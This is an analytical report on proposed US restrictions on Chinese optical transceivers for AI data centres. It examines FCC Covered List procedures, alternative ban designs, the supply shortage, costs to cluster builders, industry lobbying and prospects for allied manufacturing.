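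Under its information and communications technology rules, the Commerce Department can block private buyers' transactions with companies tied to a "foreign adversary" if it finds that the transactions pose an unacceptable risk. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the programme, banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and Chinese technology for internet-connected cars in 2025. It could use the same power to block Chinese transceivers.

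Tariffs make Chinese products more expensive without banning them. The president or trade officials set them, usually after an investigation, and the rate depends on where a product was made. The Thai rate would normally apply to a module that Innolight assembles in Thailand. A 20% tariff on a $1,000 module would add $200, or $700 for the 3.5 modules that each accelerator may need. That is less than 2% of the server's cost per accelerator, so most buyers would pay it rather than leave accelerators idle.

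The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Companies cannot get the approval they need to import or sell new models of anything on it.

| Tool | Who decides | Trigger | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | Pentagon | Ties to China's military | Pentagon purchases from the company |
| Section 889 | Congress | Being named in the law | Federal purchases, and contracts with users of the equipment |
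| Covered List | Security agencies or Congress, with the FCC enforcing | Finding of unacceptable risk | Import and sale of new models |
| Commerce technology rules | Commerce Department | Foreign-adversary ties and unacceptable risk | Whatever transactions Commerce specifies |
| Tariffs | President or trade officials | Usually a trade or security investigation | Nothing outright |

### Why a transceiver needs FCC approval

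The FCC, which regulates radio and telecoms, has power over optical modules because their fast digital circuits give off some radio energy. This energy can interfere with other equipment, so the federal rules in eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* require companies to get most digital devices authorised before selling them. The FCC's definition of a digital device starts at 9,000 timing pulses per second, and the signal processor in an 800G module uses billions.

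Under FCC rules, a phone or other radio transmitter needs certification, in which an approved private body reviews the test results. Digital circuitry goes through a lighter procedure called a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, in which the supplier tests the product and declares that it complies. Optical transceivers would normally use this lighter procedure.

Some parts need no authorisation of their own, including those a manufacturer buys to build into a larger product. A switch maker could rely on this exemption for modules it installs before sale. The exemption fits less well when a data centre buys modules separately. A plug-in module connects its host to outside equipment by cable, so it looks more like a peripheral, which needs authorisation. This distinction would matter less if the modules were on the Covered List, because the FCC decided in 2022 that listed equipment cannot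 use the exemptions.

The declaration procedure could make a transceiver ban hard to enforce. Suppliers do not have to register their declarations with the FCC, so officials have no complete record of which models were already on sale. The FCC has proposed making suppliers register them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The FCC has also proposed requiring full certification for every device in a product class that the Covered List restricts.

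### From security finding to waiver

The FCC publishes the Covered List but cannot choose what goes on it. Congress can require an entry, or an authorised body such as the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security or a White House committee of security officials can find that equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC cannot act on transceivers until it has such a finding, although news reports describe the measure as an FCC ban.

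The law allows a listing on any of three grounds: the equipment can route traffic or see user data, someone could use it to disrupt a network remotely, or it "otherwise" poses an unacceptable risk. An ordinary transceiver cannot pick out or redirect traffic, and disabling one remotely would be difficult, so officials would probably have to rely on the third ground.

The FCC's March 2026 addition of foreign-made routers to its Covered List is a precedent for listing transceivers. The finding behind that decision cited both cyberattacks and a "supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt the U.S. economy," according to Covington's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026). The supply argument fits transceivers better than the spying argument does.

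Once security officials issue a finding, an FCC bureau adds the equipment to the list without re-examining the threat. This usually happens the next business day, according to *Tip of the Spear*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026). For example, security officials issued their finding on inverters and robots on 27 July 2026, and the FCC listed both the next day.

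Once equipment is on the FCC's Covered List, companies cannot get new models authorised, and without authorisation they cannot import or market them. Every applicant for FCC approval must also certify that its product is not on the list. Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List* calls a listing a "de facto market-entry ban" for new models.

After a listing, companies can keep importing and selling models that already have authorisation unless the FCC takes a further step, which it has had the power to do since October 2025. It used that power on 26 June 2026 to stop imports of older equipment from firms such as Huawei. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' policy brief *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes this as closing a loophole.

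Even then, owners can keep using what they have installed. The FCC runs a "rip and replace" programme that helps small telecoms operators remove banned equipment, and it bars operators from spending federal subsidies on listed equipment, according to National Law Review. Neither measure would make a private data centre remove its transceivers. But if the FCC later stopped imports of older modules too, operators could run short of matching spares.

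Companies can ask for two kinds of relief. One is a conditional approval from the Pentagon or Homeland Security, which exempts a new product from the list. Applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Netgear, Adtran and Amazon won approvals for routers within about a month of the March listing.

A waiver lets a manufacturer change a product that the FCC approved before the listing. Without one, even a security update to the firmware could break the rules. The FCC has waived the restriction for software and firmware updates to drones and routers until 2029, and has issued a similar waiver for inverters and robots. It has also let some router makers change hardware because of parts shortages, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026) reports that requests keep arriving. Transceivers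 would need a similar waiver, or a listing could stop operators from fixing security flaws.

### From Huawei to whole product classes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | The FCC lists Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua equipment |
| November 2022 | It stops authorising new equipment covered by those entries |
| October 2025 | It bars new devices that contain listed companies' radio modules |
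| December 2025 | It lists foreign-made drones and their critical components |
| March 2026 | It lists foreign-made consumer routers |
| June 2026 | It stops imports of older equipment that it listed in 2024 or earlier |
| July 2026 | It lists foreign-made inverters and advanced robots, and votes to bar new devices with listed companies' chips |
| August 2026 | It narrows the inverter entry |
| October 2026 | The chip rule takes effect, and the FCC votes to bar Chinese test laboratories |

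The early entries targeted particular companies. After the first five, the FCC added the Russian software firm Kaspersky and several Chinese telecoms operators. The drone entry of December 2025 was the first to cover a whole class of foreign-made products, regardless of manufacturer. It also covered parts, including batteries, cameras and motors, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. Congress had required the FCC to list the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel unless security agencies cleared them by that month.

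Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that the later product-class entries also depend on where a product is made, not on the manufacturer's nationality. An American company that makes consumer routers in Taiwan therefore needs a conditional approval for new models. Even so, Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the rules are widely understood to target China.

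Broad categories can catch products that pose little danger, and the inverter entry needed correcting within a month. On 20 August, the FCC (2026) limited the entry to inverters that work alongside the public grid and contain, or can accept, a part for remote communication. The Pentagon had concluded that an inverter with no grid connection could cause only local problems. The new definition also excluded inverters that qualify for a tax credit for domestic production. The Pentagon specified that wired connections such as Ethernet count as well as wireless ones, so the definition was not narrower in every way.

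That test would not narrow a transceiver ban, because a transceiver's only function is communication. Officials would need another criterion to separate risky modules from harmless ones, such as who made the module or wrote its firmware.

### Parts inside other products

The FCC had banned Huawei's telecoms equipment, but other companies could still use Huawei chips in their products. The commission began to close this gap in October 2025, when it voted 3–0 to stop approving new devices that contain radio modules from blacklisted companies. According to Reuters' *US Tightens Restrictions on Chinese Telecom Gear* (2025), FCC chairman Brendan Carr said, "These present loopholes that bad actors could use."

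In July 2026, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended the ban to "logic-bearing hardware", parts that use digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 pulses per second. The definition includes chips but not housings, connectors or simple resistors. The FCC now refuses any company's device that contains a Huawei chip if it would refuse the same kind of device made by Huawei. The rule took effect on 13 October. Later that month, the FCC blocked two products that contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

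Among the rule's supporters, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) argued for a broader ban on components from listed companies, and others proposed banning logic-bearing parts from any company under a foreign adversary's control. The FCC declined to ban every component from listed companies because a rule limited to logic-bearing parts better fitted its legal powers and security goals, but it asked for comments on going further. It had received too little evidence to support the foreign-adversary ban, and left that question open too.

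The July order did not ban Chinese transceivers. The component rule applies only to companies named on the Covered List, and neither Innolight nor Eoptolink was on it. Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* correctly reports that the two companies escaped, but it also says the order put optical modules under Covered List control, which the order's text does not do. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, had named transceivers as one example of a risky component, which may explain the confusion.

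The effect of any transceiver entry therefore depends heavily on its wording. If officials listed all of Innolight's communications equipment, as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment, the FCC could refuse a new American switch containing an Innolight module. If they listed foreign-made transceivers as a class, the component rule would not apply, because it does not cover entries based on place of production.

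### Chinese test laboratories

On 29 October 2026, the FCC voted to stop accepting tests from laboratories in countries that do not give American laboratories equal treatment. The rule mainly targets China and takes effect in December 2028. Carr said that Chinese laboratories tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and American ones about 4%, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). In 2025 the FCC had barred only laboratories that the Chinese government owned or controlled.

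Carr argued that the laboratories see confidential details of new products, often months before release, and could approve insecure ones. He also defended the policy as a return to reciprocity. Until 2015, the FCC accepted tests only from the United States and countries that had agreed to recognise American laboratories. *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say the change will raise costs and disrupt supply chains.

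The vote alone does not keep out any Chinese product, because a manufacturer can have its devices tested elsewhere. The long delay gives laboratories in other countries time to expand, and they will need that time if China still tests four-fifths of electronics.

### The transceiver measure so far

The US government targeted Chinese transceiver makers before moving to restrict their products. In October 2025, the Pentagon recommended adding Innolight to the 1260H list, and it added the company eight months later. On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. The ban was meant to take effect before the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*.

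In September, members of Congress introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. The bill is much narrower than the FCC plan, since most AI data centres serve private customers. But a law would last longer than an FCC listing, because only Congress can repeal it. Security agencies can withdraw a finding in a day, for instance as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

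The FCC plan was still advancing on 18 November despite lobbying by Amazon, Google, Meta and other technology companies, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). They said the administration could still shelve it. No rule had been published by early December, but the FCC can list equipment the day after it receives a finding, so it could still act before the end of the year.

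The draft's scope is also unclear. TrendForce, in comments carried by I-Connect007, noted that officials had not explained what counts as a "new model" or a "Chinese manufacturer". Each possible definition would produce a different ban:

- A ban on modules made in China would miss those that Innolight and Eoptolink make in Thailand.
- A ban on modules from Chinese-owned companies would include those factories, but officials would have to trace ownership through brands such as TeraHop.
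- A ban on all foreign-made modules, like the router rule, would also hit Fabrinet's Thai factories.

Restrictions based on ownership would best fit the stated worry about Beijing, because the Chinese government can pressure Innolight wherever its factories are. But every product-class entry so far has been based on where products are made. If officials followed that pattern, they would need conditional approvals to protect the allied suppliers that American buyers would turn to.

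How soon a ban would disrupt supply depends on what counts as a "new model". If the 800G and 1.6T modules already on sale could stay on the market, the ban might have little effect until buyers moved to 3.2T. If any hardware revision counted as a new model, the ban could disrupt supply within months.

### Why the FCC leads

The administration has preferred to act through the FCC, although Commerce seems the natural agency because its technology rules target companies tied to foreign adversaries. Goel and colleagues attribute this preference to the FCC's reach and speed. Almost every electronic device needs FCC authorisation, so the Covered List can reach most of the technology market. The inverter listing took a day once the security finding was ready, whereas Commerce asked for comments on its connected-car rule in March 2024 and finished it in January 2025.

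The list is also flexible, because officials can write a broad entry and then exempt the products they trust. They can leave older models on sale at first and restrict them later, which reduces the disruption to buyers.

Listings are also hard to challenge in court. A bureau within the FCC makes them, and the FCC has argued that companies must ask the full commission to review the bureau's decision before they can sue. Three months after the December 2025 drone listing, opponents were still asking the FCC to reconsider it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) urged the FCC to deny their request.

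Politics may matter as much as law. AsiaOne describes the FCC as a notable exception to President Trump's softer approach to China in his second term. Commerce also controls exports of AI chips, one of the most sensitive subjects in talks with Beijing. An FCC notice about equipment approvals may look less provocative than a Commerce ban, though China retaliated against FCC restrictions in August.

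### Objections and the chairman's defence

Opponents of the listings can argue that the FCC has exceeded its authority. The law behind the Covered List concerns communications equipment, which it defines as equipment essential to advanced communications services. Power inverters and robots do not clearly meet that definition. Transceivers fit it better because telecoms networks depend on them, but a company could object that modules linking accelerators inside a private building do not provide a communications service.

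Courts have generally accepted that the FCC may consider national security when it regulates equipment and telecoms companies, but they have set limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as "unjustifiably broad". The definition determined where Hikvision and Dahua could sell their cameras, and the FCC did not adopt a replacement until July 2026. A company that won a similar case over transceivers could lose two years of sales while it waited for a new rule.

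Manufacturers also complain that the rules are vague. The wireless industry group CTIA told the FCC that "logic-bearing hardware" was not specific enough for companies to know which products it covered. In response, the FCC added its definition based on timing pulses. But Wiley points out that there is still no central list of every company whose parts trigger the ban, so manufacturers have difficulty checking subsidiaries and affiliates.

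The main policy objection is cost. CCIA (2026), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimates that the FCC's 2026 actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion with the rules still under discussion. It wants the FCC to target identifiable threats. Project DISCO, the group's blog, attributes about $4.4 billion to rules based on where a product is made, and objects that these rules treat equipment from close allies like equipment from China. CCIA's members would bear some of these costs, so its estimates deserve caution, but the point about allies is sound, because a router from Japan exposes the United States to pressure from Beijing only if its parts come from China.

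In its July order, the FCC argued that someone has to bear the cost of insecure equipment, and that manufacturers should pay to check their suppliers because customers cannot inspect the chips inside a product. This is a good reason for the component rule but a weaker one for banning a whole class of product from every foreign country, since a manufacturer with safe suppliers still loses access to the market unless it wins an exemption.

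A White House official defended the FCC's actions to Reuters on different grounds, saying they have brought billions of dollars of investment in American factories and thousands of jobs. Both this argument and the requirement that companies seeking conditional approval plan to move production to the United States concern industrial policy. Moving a factory can reduce dependence on foreign supply, but it does not show that the product is free of malicious code. The requirement makes more sense for transceivers, where a supply cutoff is a greater danger than spying, as long as companies can build the factories before they need the modules.

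## What would a ban do to the building of AI data centres?

A ban on Chinese transceivers could have almost no effect before 2028 or could delay new AI clusters by several quarters, depending on which companies and models it covers. A ban on Innolight and Eoptolink modules would affect the companies that sell about 60% of the world's modules at 800G and above, whereas no one yet makes 3.2T modules in volume. Any ban that covered current models would worsen an existing shortage.

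### The shortage before any ban

Demand for fast data-centre optics exceeded supply by about 30% in August 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*, a blog post on LightCounting's research. Laser makers could not produce enough indium phosphide chips, and the machines that grow the laser layers were on back order. Cloud companies that used to buy from two or three suppliers were expanding to between five and seven.

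McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts a deeper shortage, with production of 800G modules falling 40% to 60% short of demand through 2027 and production of 1.6T modules falling 30% to 40% short through 2029. The blog post's 30% is a percentage of supply, while McKinsey's figures are percentages of demand. If supply is 100 and demand is 130, the shortfall is 30 out of 130, or about 23% of demand.

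McKinsey's forecast deserves caution. Buyers who fear a shortage may place the same order with several suppliers, which makes demand look larger than it is. Shipments of 1.6T modules grew by half in one quarter of 2026, so any forecast for 2029 depends heavily on how fast factories keep expanding. McKinsey also has a possible conflict of interest, because it calls for large investments in optics and sells advice to companies that might make them.

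A ban would probably shift the bottleneck from lasers to assembly. Innolight and Eoptolink buy many of their lasers from American and Japanese companies. If they made fewer modules for American customers, other module makers could buy some of those lasers, but they would need more assembly lines to use them.

### Six ways to write the ban

The table compares six designs. All except the limits on federal systems and on Chinese parts would, at least at first, apply only to new models and leave authorised ones on sale. The security column is a judgement based on the risks of sabotage and a supply cutoff.

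| Design | What it covers | When it would affect building | Easiest way round it | Security gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named companies | New models from listed firms, wherever they build | From the next model or revision | Joint ventures, or Chinese suppliers not on the list | High if the list is complete |
| Made in China | New models from factories in China | Slowly, if at all | Assembly in Thailand or Malaysia | Some against a cutoff, little against sabotage |
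| All new Chinese models | Every speed class | From the next revision of 800G or 1.6T modules | Selling old designs for longer | Grows as old models leave the market |
| 3.2T and above | The next speed class | 2028 or 2029 | More 1.6T modules, or a speed just below the limit | None for current modules |
| Federal systems only | Sensitive government systems | Up to five years after a law passes | Little need, since commercial sites are exempt | High, but for few systems |
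| Chinese parts in any module | Most modules, including Western ones | Almost at once | Concealing where a part came from | Depends on the part |

A ban on named companies would also cover products from Innolight's factories in Thailand and Indonesia. Selling under another brand, such as Innolight's TeraHop, would offer little protection, because the FCC considers all the circumstances when it decides who produced a device and treats a listed company's subsidiaries and affiliates as listed too. Counterpoint Research suggests that Chinese makers might restructure or form joint ventures, in which case officials would have to decide how much Chinese ownership to allow.

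The list would also need to be long. HG Genuine and other Chinese makers could compete for Innolight's and Eoptolink's orders if it named only those two. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine together have 51% of data-centre optical revenue.

Listing a company could also trigger the FCC's component rule, which would affect switches as well as modules. TrendForce, in comments carried by I-Connect007, says the restrictions could extend to co-packaged optics because the optical engines sit inside the switch. An American switch maker might then have to redesign a product because of one Chinese part.

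A ban on goods made in China would disrupt data centre construction the least, because Innolight and Eoptolink already make many of their American customers' modules in Thailand. Cignal AI calls any rule based on country of origin "straightforward to route around". Such a ban would also apply to modules that Coherent makes in China.

Such a rule would still make it harder for Beijing to cut off the supply of modules assembled outside China. It would do little about sabotage, because Beijing could order the parent company to change the firmware.

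Analysts disagree about which approach officials will choose. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) suggests a ban may copy the recent inverter listing, which depends on where a product is made. Cignal AI thought the first news reports pointed to a rule based on companies. Officials have not published the draft, so both are guessing from limited evidence.

### When is a module new?

A ban on all new Chinese models would let the 800G and 1.6T modules already on sale stay on the market, but it could block revised versions of them. Makers keep changing these products to fit cheaper parts, switch suppliers and fix faults. Cignal AI expects another round of cost reductions for 800G modules and many revisions to 1.6T modules, which are still at an early stage. It thinks officials would count all these revisions as new models.

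FCC rules support that reading, because once the agency lists a class of product, even a small change to an authorised model can need a waiver. This would cause the most trouble during a shortage. If a module maker ran out of one company's laser, it would normally test a similar one from another supplier and keep the production line running. Under a strict ban, that change could turn an approved module into a prohibited one, and the maker would have to wait for the original laser or apply for a waiver.

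If the FCC granted such waivers from the start, as it has for some routers, a ban on new models would take effect gradually as buyers moved to new designs. Without waivers, it could disrupt supply within months, even though officials had described it as a ban on future products.

Buyers also cannot be sure that authorised models would stay on sale. In August 2026 the FCC began considering import limits on some authorised equipment that it had listed in December 2025, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026). A cloud company planning three years of construction might therefore avoid Chinese modules even while they were still legal.

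### The 3.2T option

Officials could avoid much of this uncertainty by banning only Chinese modules that carry at least 3.2 terabits per second (3.2T). Morgan Stanley told clients in October 2026 that the administration was considering this, and two unnamed people confirmed it to Reuters, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026). The bank expects production of these modules to increase from 2028 and widespread installation to follow in 2029. Cignal AI also expects 3.2T modules to enter production in 2028.

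The threshold would not affect today's supply. Chinese makers could keep selling 800G and 1.6T modules, revise their designs and replace scarce parts. American and allied companies would have about two years to expand before large orders for 3.2T modules arrived. Beijing would also have less reason to retaliate, because Innolight would keep its current American sales.

Because customers are slow to approve suppliers, a buyer that expected a ban in 2028 would have to choose a permitted supplier in 2026 or 2027. If officials waited until 3.2T modules reached the market to act, the banned suppliers' rivals would not have time to prepare.

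A speed limit would also encourage companies to build just below it. An operator could install two 1.6T modules instead of one 3.2T module, though this would take more space and power. Innolight has said it is taking part in Google's project to develop a 2.4T module, which a 3.2T ban would not cover. Officials could close this gap by banning all modules faster than 1.6T.

The ban's main weakness is that it would do nothing about the modules that data centres are installing now. If someone had hidden a shutdown function in an 800G module, the function would still be there in 2029. American buyers would also depend on Chinese factories for at least two more years, and longer if they kept ordering slower modules to avoid the ban. The 3.2T option is meant to stop this dependence from carrying over into the next generation, and it makes sense only if officials think they can wait that long to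 address the danger.

### Federal systems and Chinese parts

The September bill, sponsored by two Republican and two Democratic senators, would bar modules made by Innolight and Eoptolink from sensitive government systems. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026) reports that agencies would have five years to comply. The commerce and defence secretaries could add other companies to the ban.

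A ban covering only government sites would barely affect the building of commercial data centres. Coherent and other suppliers cannot replace Innolight across the whole market, but they should be able to supply a small number of government sites, especially with five years' notice. Cloud companies that sell to the government could use approved modules in those sites and keep buying Chinese ones for the rest.

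The bill would protect the systems where sabotage might do the most harm. Its supporters also worry that Beijing could use transceivers to disrupt access to commercial AI tools and cloud services, but the bill would not prevent that because it only restricts federal purchasing. The bill would also do little to reduce China's power to cut off supply, because most AI data centres would still rely on Chinese modules.

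A ban would be most disruptive if it covered Chinese parts inside any module. An American module may contain an isolator or fibre array from China, which makes many of the world's passive optical parts. One networking equipment vendor told Fierce Network that the impact of a ban "ranges pretty wildly" depending on whether it covers finished modules or the parts inside them.

The security benefit of a ban would depend on which parts it covered. A fibre array has no software and so cannot disable anything on command. Banning Chinese fibre arrays would therefore help only against a supply cutoff, and it would itself cause the shortage that officials fear from China. A ban on Chinese microcontrollers and firmware would make more sense, because firmware can turn off a laser.

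The FCC's July component rule does not cover firmware, though Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box* notes that the commission again raised the option of covering it in a further notice. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade group whose members build networks and data centres, objects that broad rules would make companies liable for supplier information they cannot independently verify. Verification is difficult for a module with parts from several layers of suppliers, but less so for firmware, which a large buyer can demand to inspect.

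### What companies told the White House

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which lobbies for technology companies, wrote to the FCC on 13 August, nine days after news of the planned ban. It asked the agency to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the Covered List and warned that supply disruption could slow data-centre building and weaken American leadership in AI.

Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the network equipment maker Cisco also made their case in meetings with officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council, according to the Reuters reports. Microsoft has 35 American data centres under construction and another 134 planned.

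The executives said American companies could need up to a decade to comply with a ban, AsiaOne reports. They also warned that China might respond by stopping exports of indium phosphide. That would hurt the American laser and module makers that the government was relying on to replace Chinese supply.

John Miller of ITI said a ban could bring the construction of AI data centres "to a halt". He said many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, which could sit unused until transceivers arrived.

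All these companies have an interest in opposing a ban. Cloud companies want many suppliers and low prices, and any delay would cost them money. Their warnings still deserve attention, because they know which modules they have ordered and which suppliers they have approved. But they have not published that information, and the estimate of up to a decade is hard to assess without knowing what they assumed the ban would cover.

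Some of the industry's wider objections do not apply well to a transceiver ban. CCIA wants rules that focus on foreign adversaries, and a ban on Innolight and Eoptolink would do that more than the router ban did. The group's cost estimate covers all of the FCC's 2026 measures, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a transceiver ban alone.

### How long and how costly?

Independent estimates are less dramatic than Miller's warning, but they also point to delays. Counterpoint Research thinks that restricting imports could delay the next 800G and 1.6T clusters by "multiple quarters", because Western suppliers could not quickly replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output. TrendForce expects a broad, rapid ban to raise costs and lengthen delivery times, but thinks officials may let authorised products remain in use and review new ones more strictly.

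Cignal AI also expects higher prices and slower building if a ban takes effect. It thinks Fabrinet, the contract manufacturer in Thailand, would need years to replace the largest Chinese suppliers. Yet Cignal AI left its market forecast unchanged in August because it doubted the ban would last. It pointed out that the administration had exempted transceivers from tariffs in 2025 and that the Commerce Department had shelved restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment after the trade truce. Reuters' November report that the plan was advancing weakens this argument, though officials could still drop the plan.

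These three firms sell research to the industry and have no obvious direct stake in a ban, but some of their customers would gain from one and others would lose. The two equipment vendors that Fierce Network interviewed have a clearer interest, because they need modules for their own products. One said a ban would "effectively halt" building in the United States. The other expected only "some pain", with slower construction or more expensive transceivers.

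If officials banned all Chinese modules at once, building would slow sharply, but a complete halt is unlikely. Other suppliers have up to 27% of the market for modules at 800G and above. Assuming American buyers take 60% of these modules worldwide, which is not a published figure, those suppliers could meet up to 45% of American demand if they sold everything to the United States and buyers elsewhere switched to Chinese modules.

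Higher prices would matter much less than a shortage of modules. One vendor said manufacturers expect American-made equipment to cost about 25% more, while customers expect to pay only 5% to 7% extra. A 25% increase would add $250 to the price of a $1,000 module. With 3.5 modules per accelerator, that adds $875, or about 2% of the server's cost per accelerator. Even if module prices doubled, they would add less than 9% to that cost.

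A ban might hurt smaller buyers more than hyperscalers. In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be 'terrible,' analysts say*, Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro predicts sharp price rises across the industry, not only for hyperscalers. Large cloud companies can prepay for a factory's output, which may leave regional broadband companies with whatever remains. One equipment vendor expects this to happen, as it did with memory chips.

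Investors reacted mildly to the November report that the ban was moving ahead. Coherent's shares rose 2.2% and Lumentum's 1.5%. Investors may have doubted that a ban would happen, or thought that companies already selling everything they make could not quickly take much of Innolight's business.

### From missing modules to idle accelerators

The damage from a shortage depends on where in the network the modules are missing. The earlier cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with twin-port modules in its switches, needs 350,000 modules, of which 150,000 connect accelerators to leaf switches, 100,000 connect leaf to spine and 100,000 connect spine to core.

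If only 75% of the transceivers arrive, an owner who wants every accelerator to communicate at full speed can connect 75,000 and must leave 25,000 idle. The missing transceivers would have cost about $88 million, while the idle servers cost about $1 billion at 2024 prices.

The owner can avoid this by installing fewer links at the top of the network. If it fills only an eighth of the connections between the spine and core switches, it needs 87,500 fewer modules, exactly the number missing. All 100,000 accelerators can then run, though distant groups exchange data much more slowly. Meta has made a similar compromise.

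With the thinner top tier, each accelerator needs 2.625 modules instead of 3.5. This protects the cluster from a moderate shortage but not from a severe one:

| Modules delivered | Idle accelerators, full network | Idle accelerators, thinner top tier |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | About 33,000 |

The calculation optimistically assumes that the owner can use any module anywhere. In practice, accelerators use single-port modules, switches use twin-port ones, and longer links need more expensive types. If the shortage affects only the modules at the accelerators' end of the links, each missing module still idles one accelerator, and removing links higher up in the network does not help.

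The price of the idle servers also overstates the loss, because the servers will still work when the modules arrive. If a server is useful for five years, each idle quarter wastes about a twentieth of its price. Leaving 25,000 accelerators idle for three months would then cost about $50 million, plus any profit the owner would have made from them. A delay of several quarters across many clusters could cost billions of dollars.

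A ban would idle far more equipment if it took effect next month than if officials announced it for 2028. A company that knows it will be short of modules can order fewer accelerators, use copper for more links or delay construction. It can do much less if it has already bought the chips, as Miller says many companies have.

### The case for acting anyway

Supporters reply that waiting will make the problem worse. The House Select Committee on China, led by the Republican John Moolenaar, said Pentagon-listed companies such as Innolight "should not be wiring America's data centers". It urged the FCC to go ahead with barring new Chinese-linked transceivers from American networks. Divyansh Kaushik, who supports tighter controls, argues in Tom's Hardware that the supply chain should be secure from the start of the building programme.

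Some officials want to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment was hard to remove once telecoms companies had built networks around it. The comparison is weak for installed hardware, because a technician can replace a plug-in module in a few minutes and buyers move to faster modules every few years anyway. Replacing Huawei equipment meant changing whole systems, many of them on remote towers.

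But the argument is stronger for factories. Each large order gives Innolight more money to expand, more experience and a closer relationship with the customer's engineers. If its market share keeps growing, rivals will have to replace more production in 2029 than they would today, although those rivals are growing too.

The risk of sabotage also rises as buyers install more modules from the same few suppliers. Operators can limit that risk without a ban by inspecting firmware and separating suppliers within a cluster. They have less reason to pay for extra factories that would protect the whole country from a supply cutoff, so the case for government action is stronger for cutoffs than for sabotage.

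Supporters of a ban can answer warnings about delays by proposing to phase it in. A start date tied to 3.2T modules would give Coherent, Fabrinet and others time to add assembly lines and get customers to approve them. The current shortage already encourages these companies to expand, but a ban would assure them of customers after the shortage ends, when Innolight might otherwise undercut them.

That assurance depends on the ban lasting. Cignal AI says contract manufacturers would need confidence that Washington would not reverse the ban six months later, and they have little reason for that confidence, given their experience. A trade deal with Beijing could end the ban and leave a manufacturer with a new factory and no protected market. Long-term purchase contracts from cloud companies would reduce that risk, because buyers would still be committed if the government lifted the ban.

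## Can the United States and its allies make their own?

Companies in the United States and allied countries already make most of the lasers and signal processors in fast transceivers, but they assemble far too few finished modules to replace Chinese supply. Under the plans announced so far, they will probably still fall well short at the end of 2027. Factories in Thailand and Malaysia could close the gap sooner than new ones in Texas. Producing there would also address most of the security concerns about relying on China, but not the concerns about American skills and jobs.

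### Why make modules at home?

Supporters of domestic production have five separate aims, and each calls for a different policy.

| Aim | Policy that would serve it | Would allied factories do? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Rules on ownership and firmware | Yes, if no Chinese company owns them |
| Freedom from coercion | Enough supply outside Beijing's reach, including parts | Mostly, except in a war over Taiwan |
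| Surge capacity | Payment for spare production lines and stocks | Partly |
| Manufacturing skill | Support for American engineering and production | Partly |
| Jobs | Support for factories in the United States | No |

A buyer who fears sabotage could use Fabrinet's factories in Thailand but not Innolight's. American companies can also pose a risk if they manufacture in China, because Beijing has power over any factory there. Coherent makes some of its modules in China, and Applied Optoelectronics' *AOI Begins Expansion of Pearland Manufacturing Campus* (2026) lists Ningbo, China, among the company's manufacturing sites.

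To be free from coercion, the United States and its allies need secure supplies of parts as well as finished modules. A factory in Texas would stop if it ran out of Chinese isolators or indium phosphide, and Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics have both just agreed to buy more Chinese substrates. Japan can help most because it already makes substrates and lasers. Taiwan is a poor place for a reserve supply, since a war over the island is the crisis most likely to cause a complete cutoff. Thailand and Malaysia are safer in that respect, though Beijing could use trade to pressure them.

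John Dexheimer, an investor in optics companies, argues in Laser Focus World's *Can the U.S. and China really ‘wall off’ AI?* that lasers, fibres, connectors and packaging depend on an international network that governments cannot easily split into national ones. He is probably right, but to be free from coercion, the United States and its allies need only a second source for each part whose shortage could stop production, and enough stock to last until that source expands.

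Surge capacity is the ability to raise output quickly in an emergency. American factories have an advantage because the Defense Production Act lets the US government make them fill national-defence orders first, a power it does not have over factories in Thailand. But a government that wanted surge capacity would have to pay companies for it, because none would otherwise leave assembly lines idle during a shortage.

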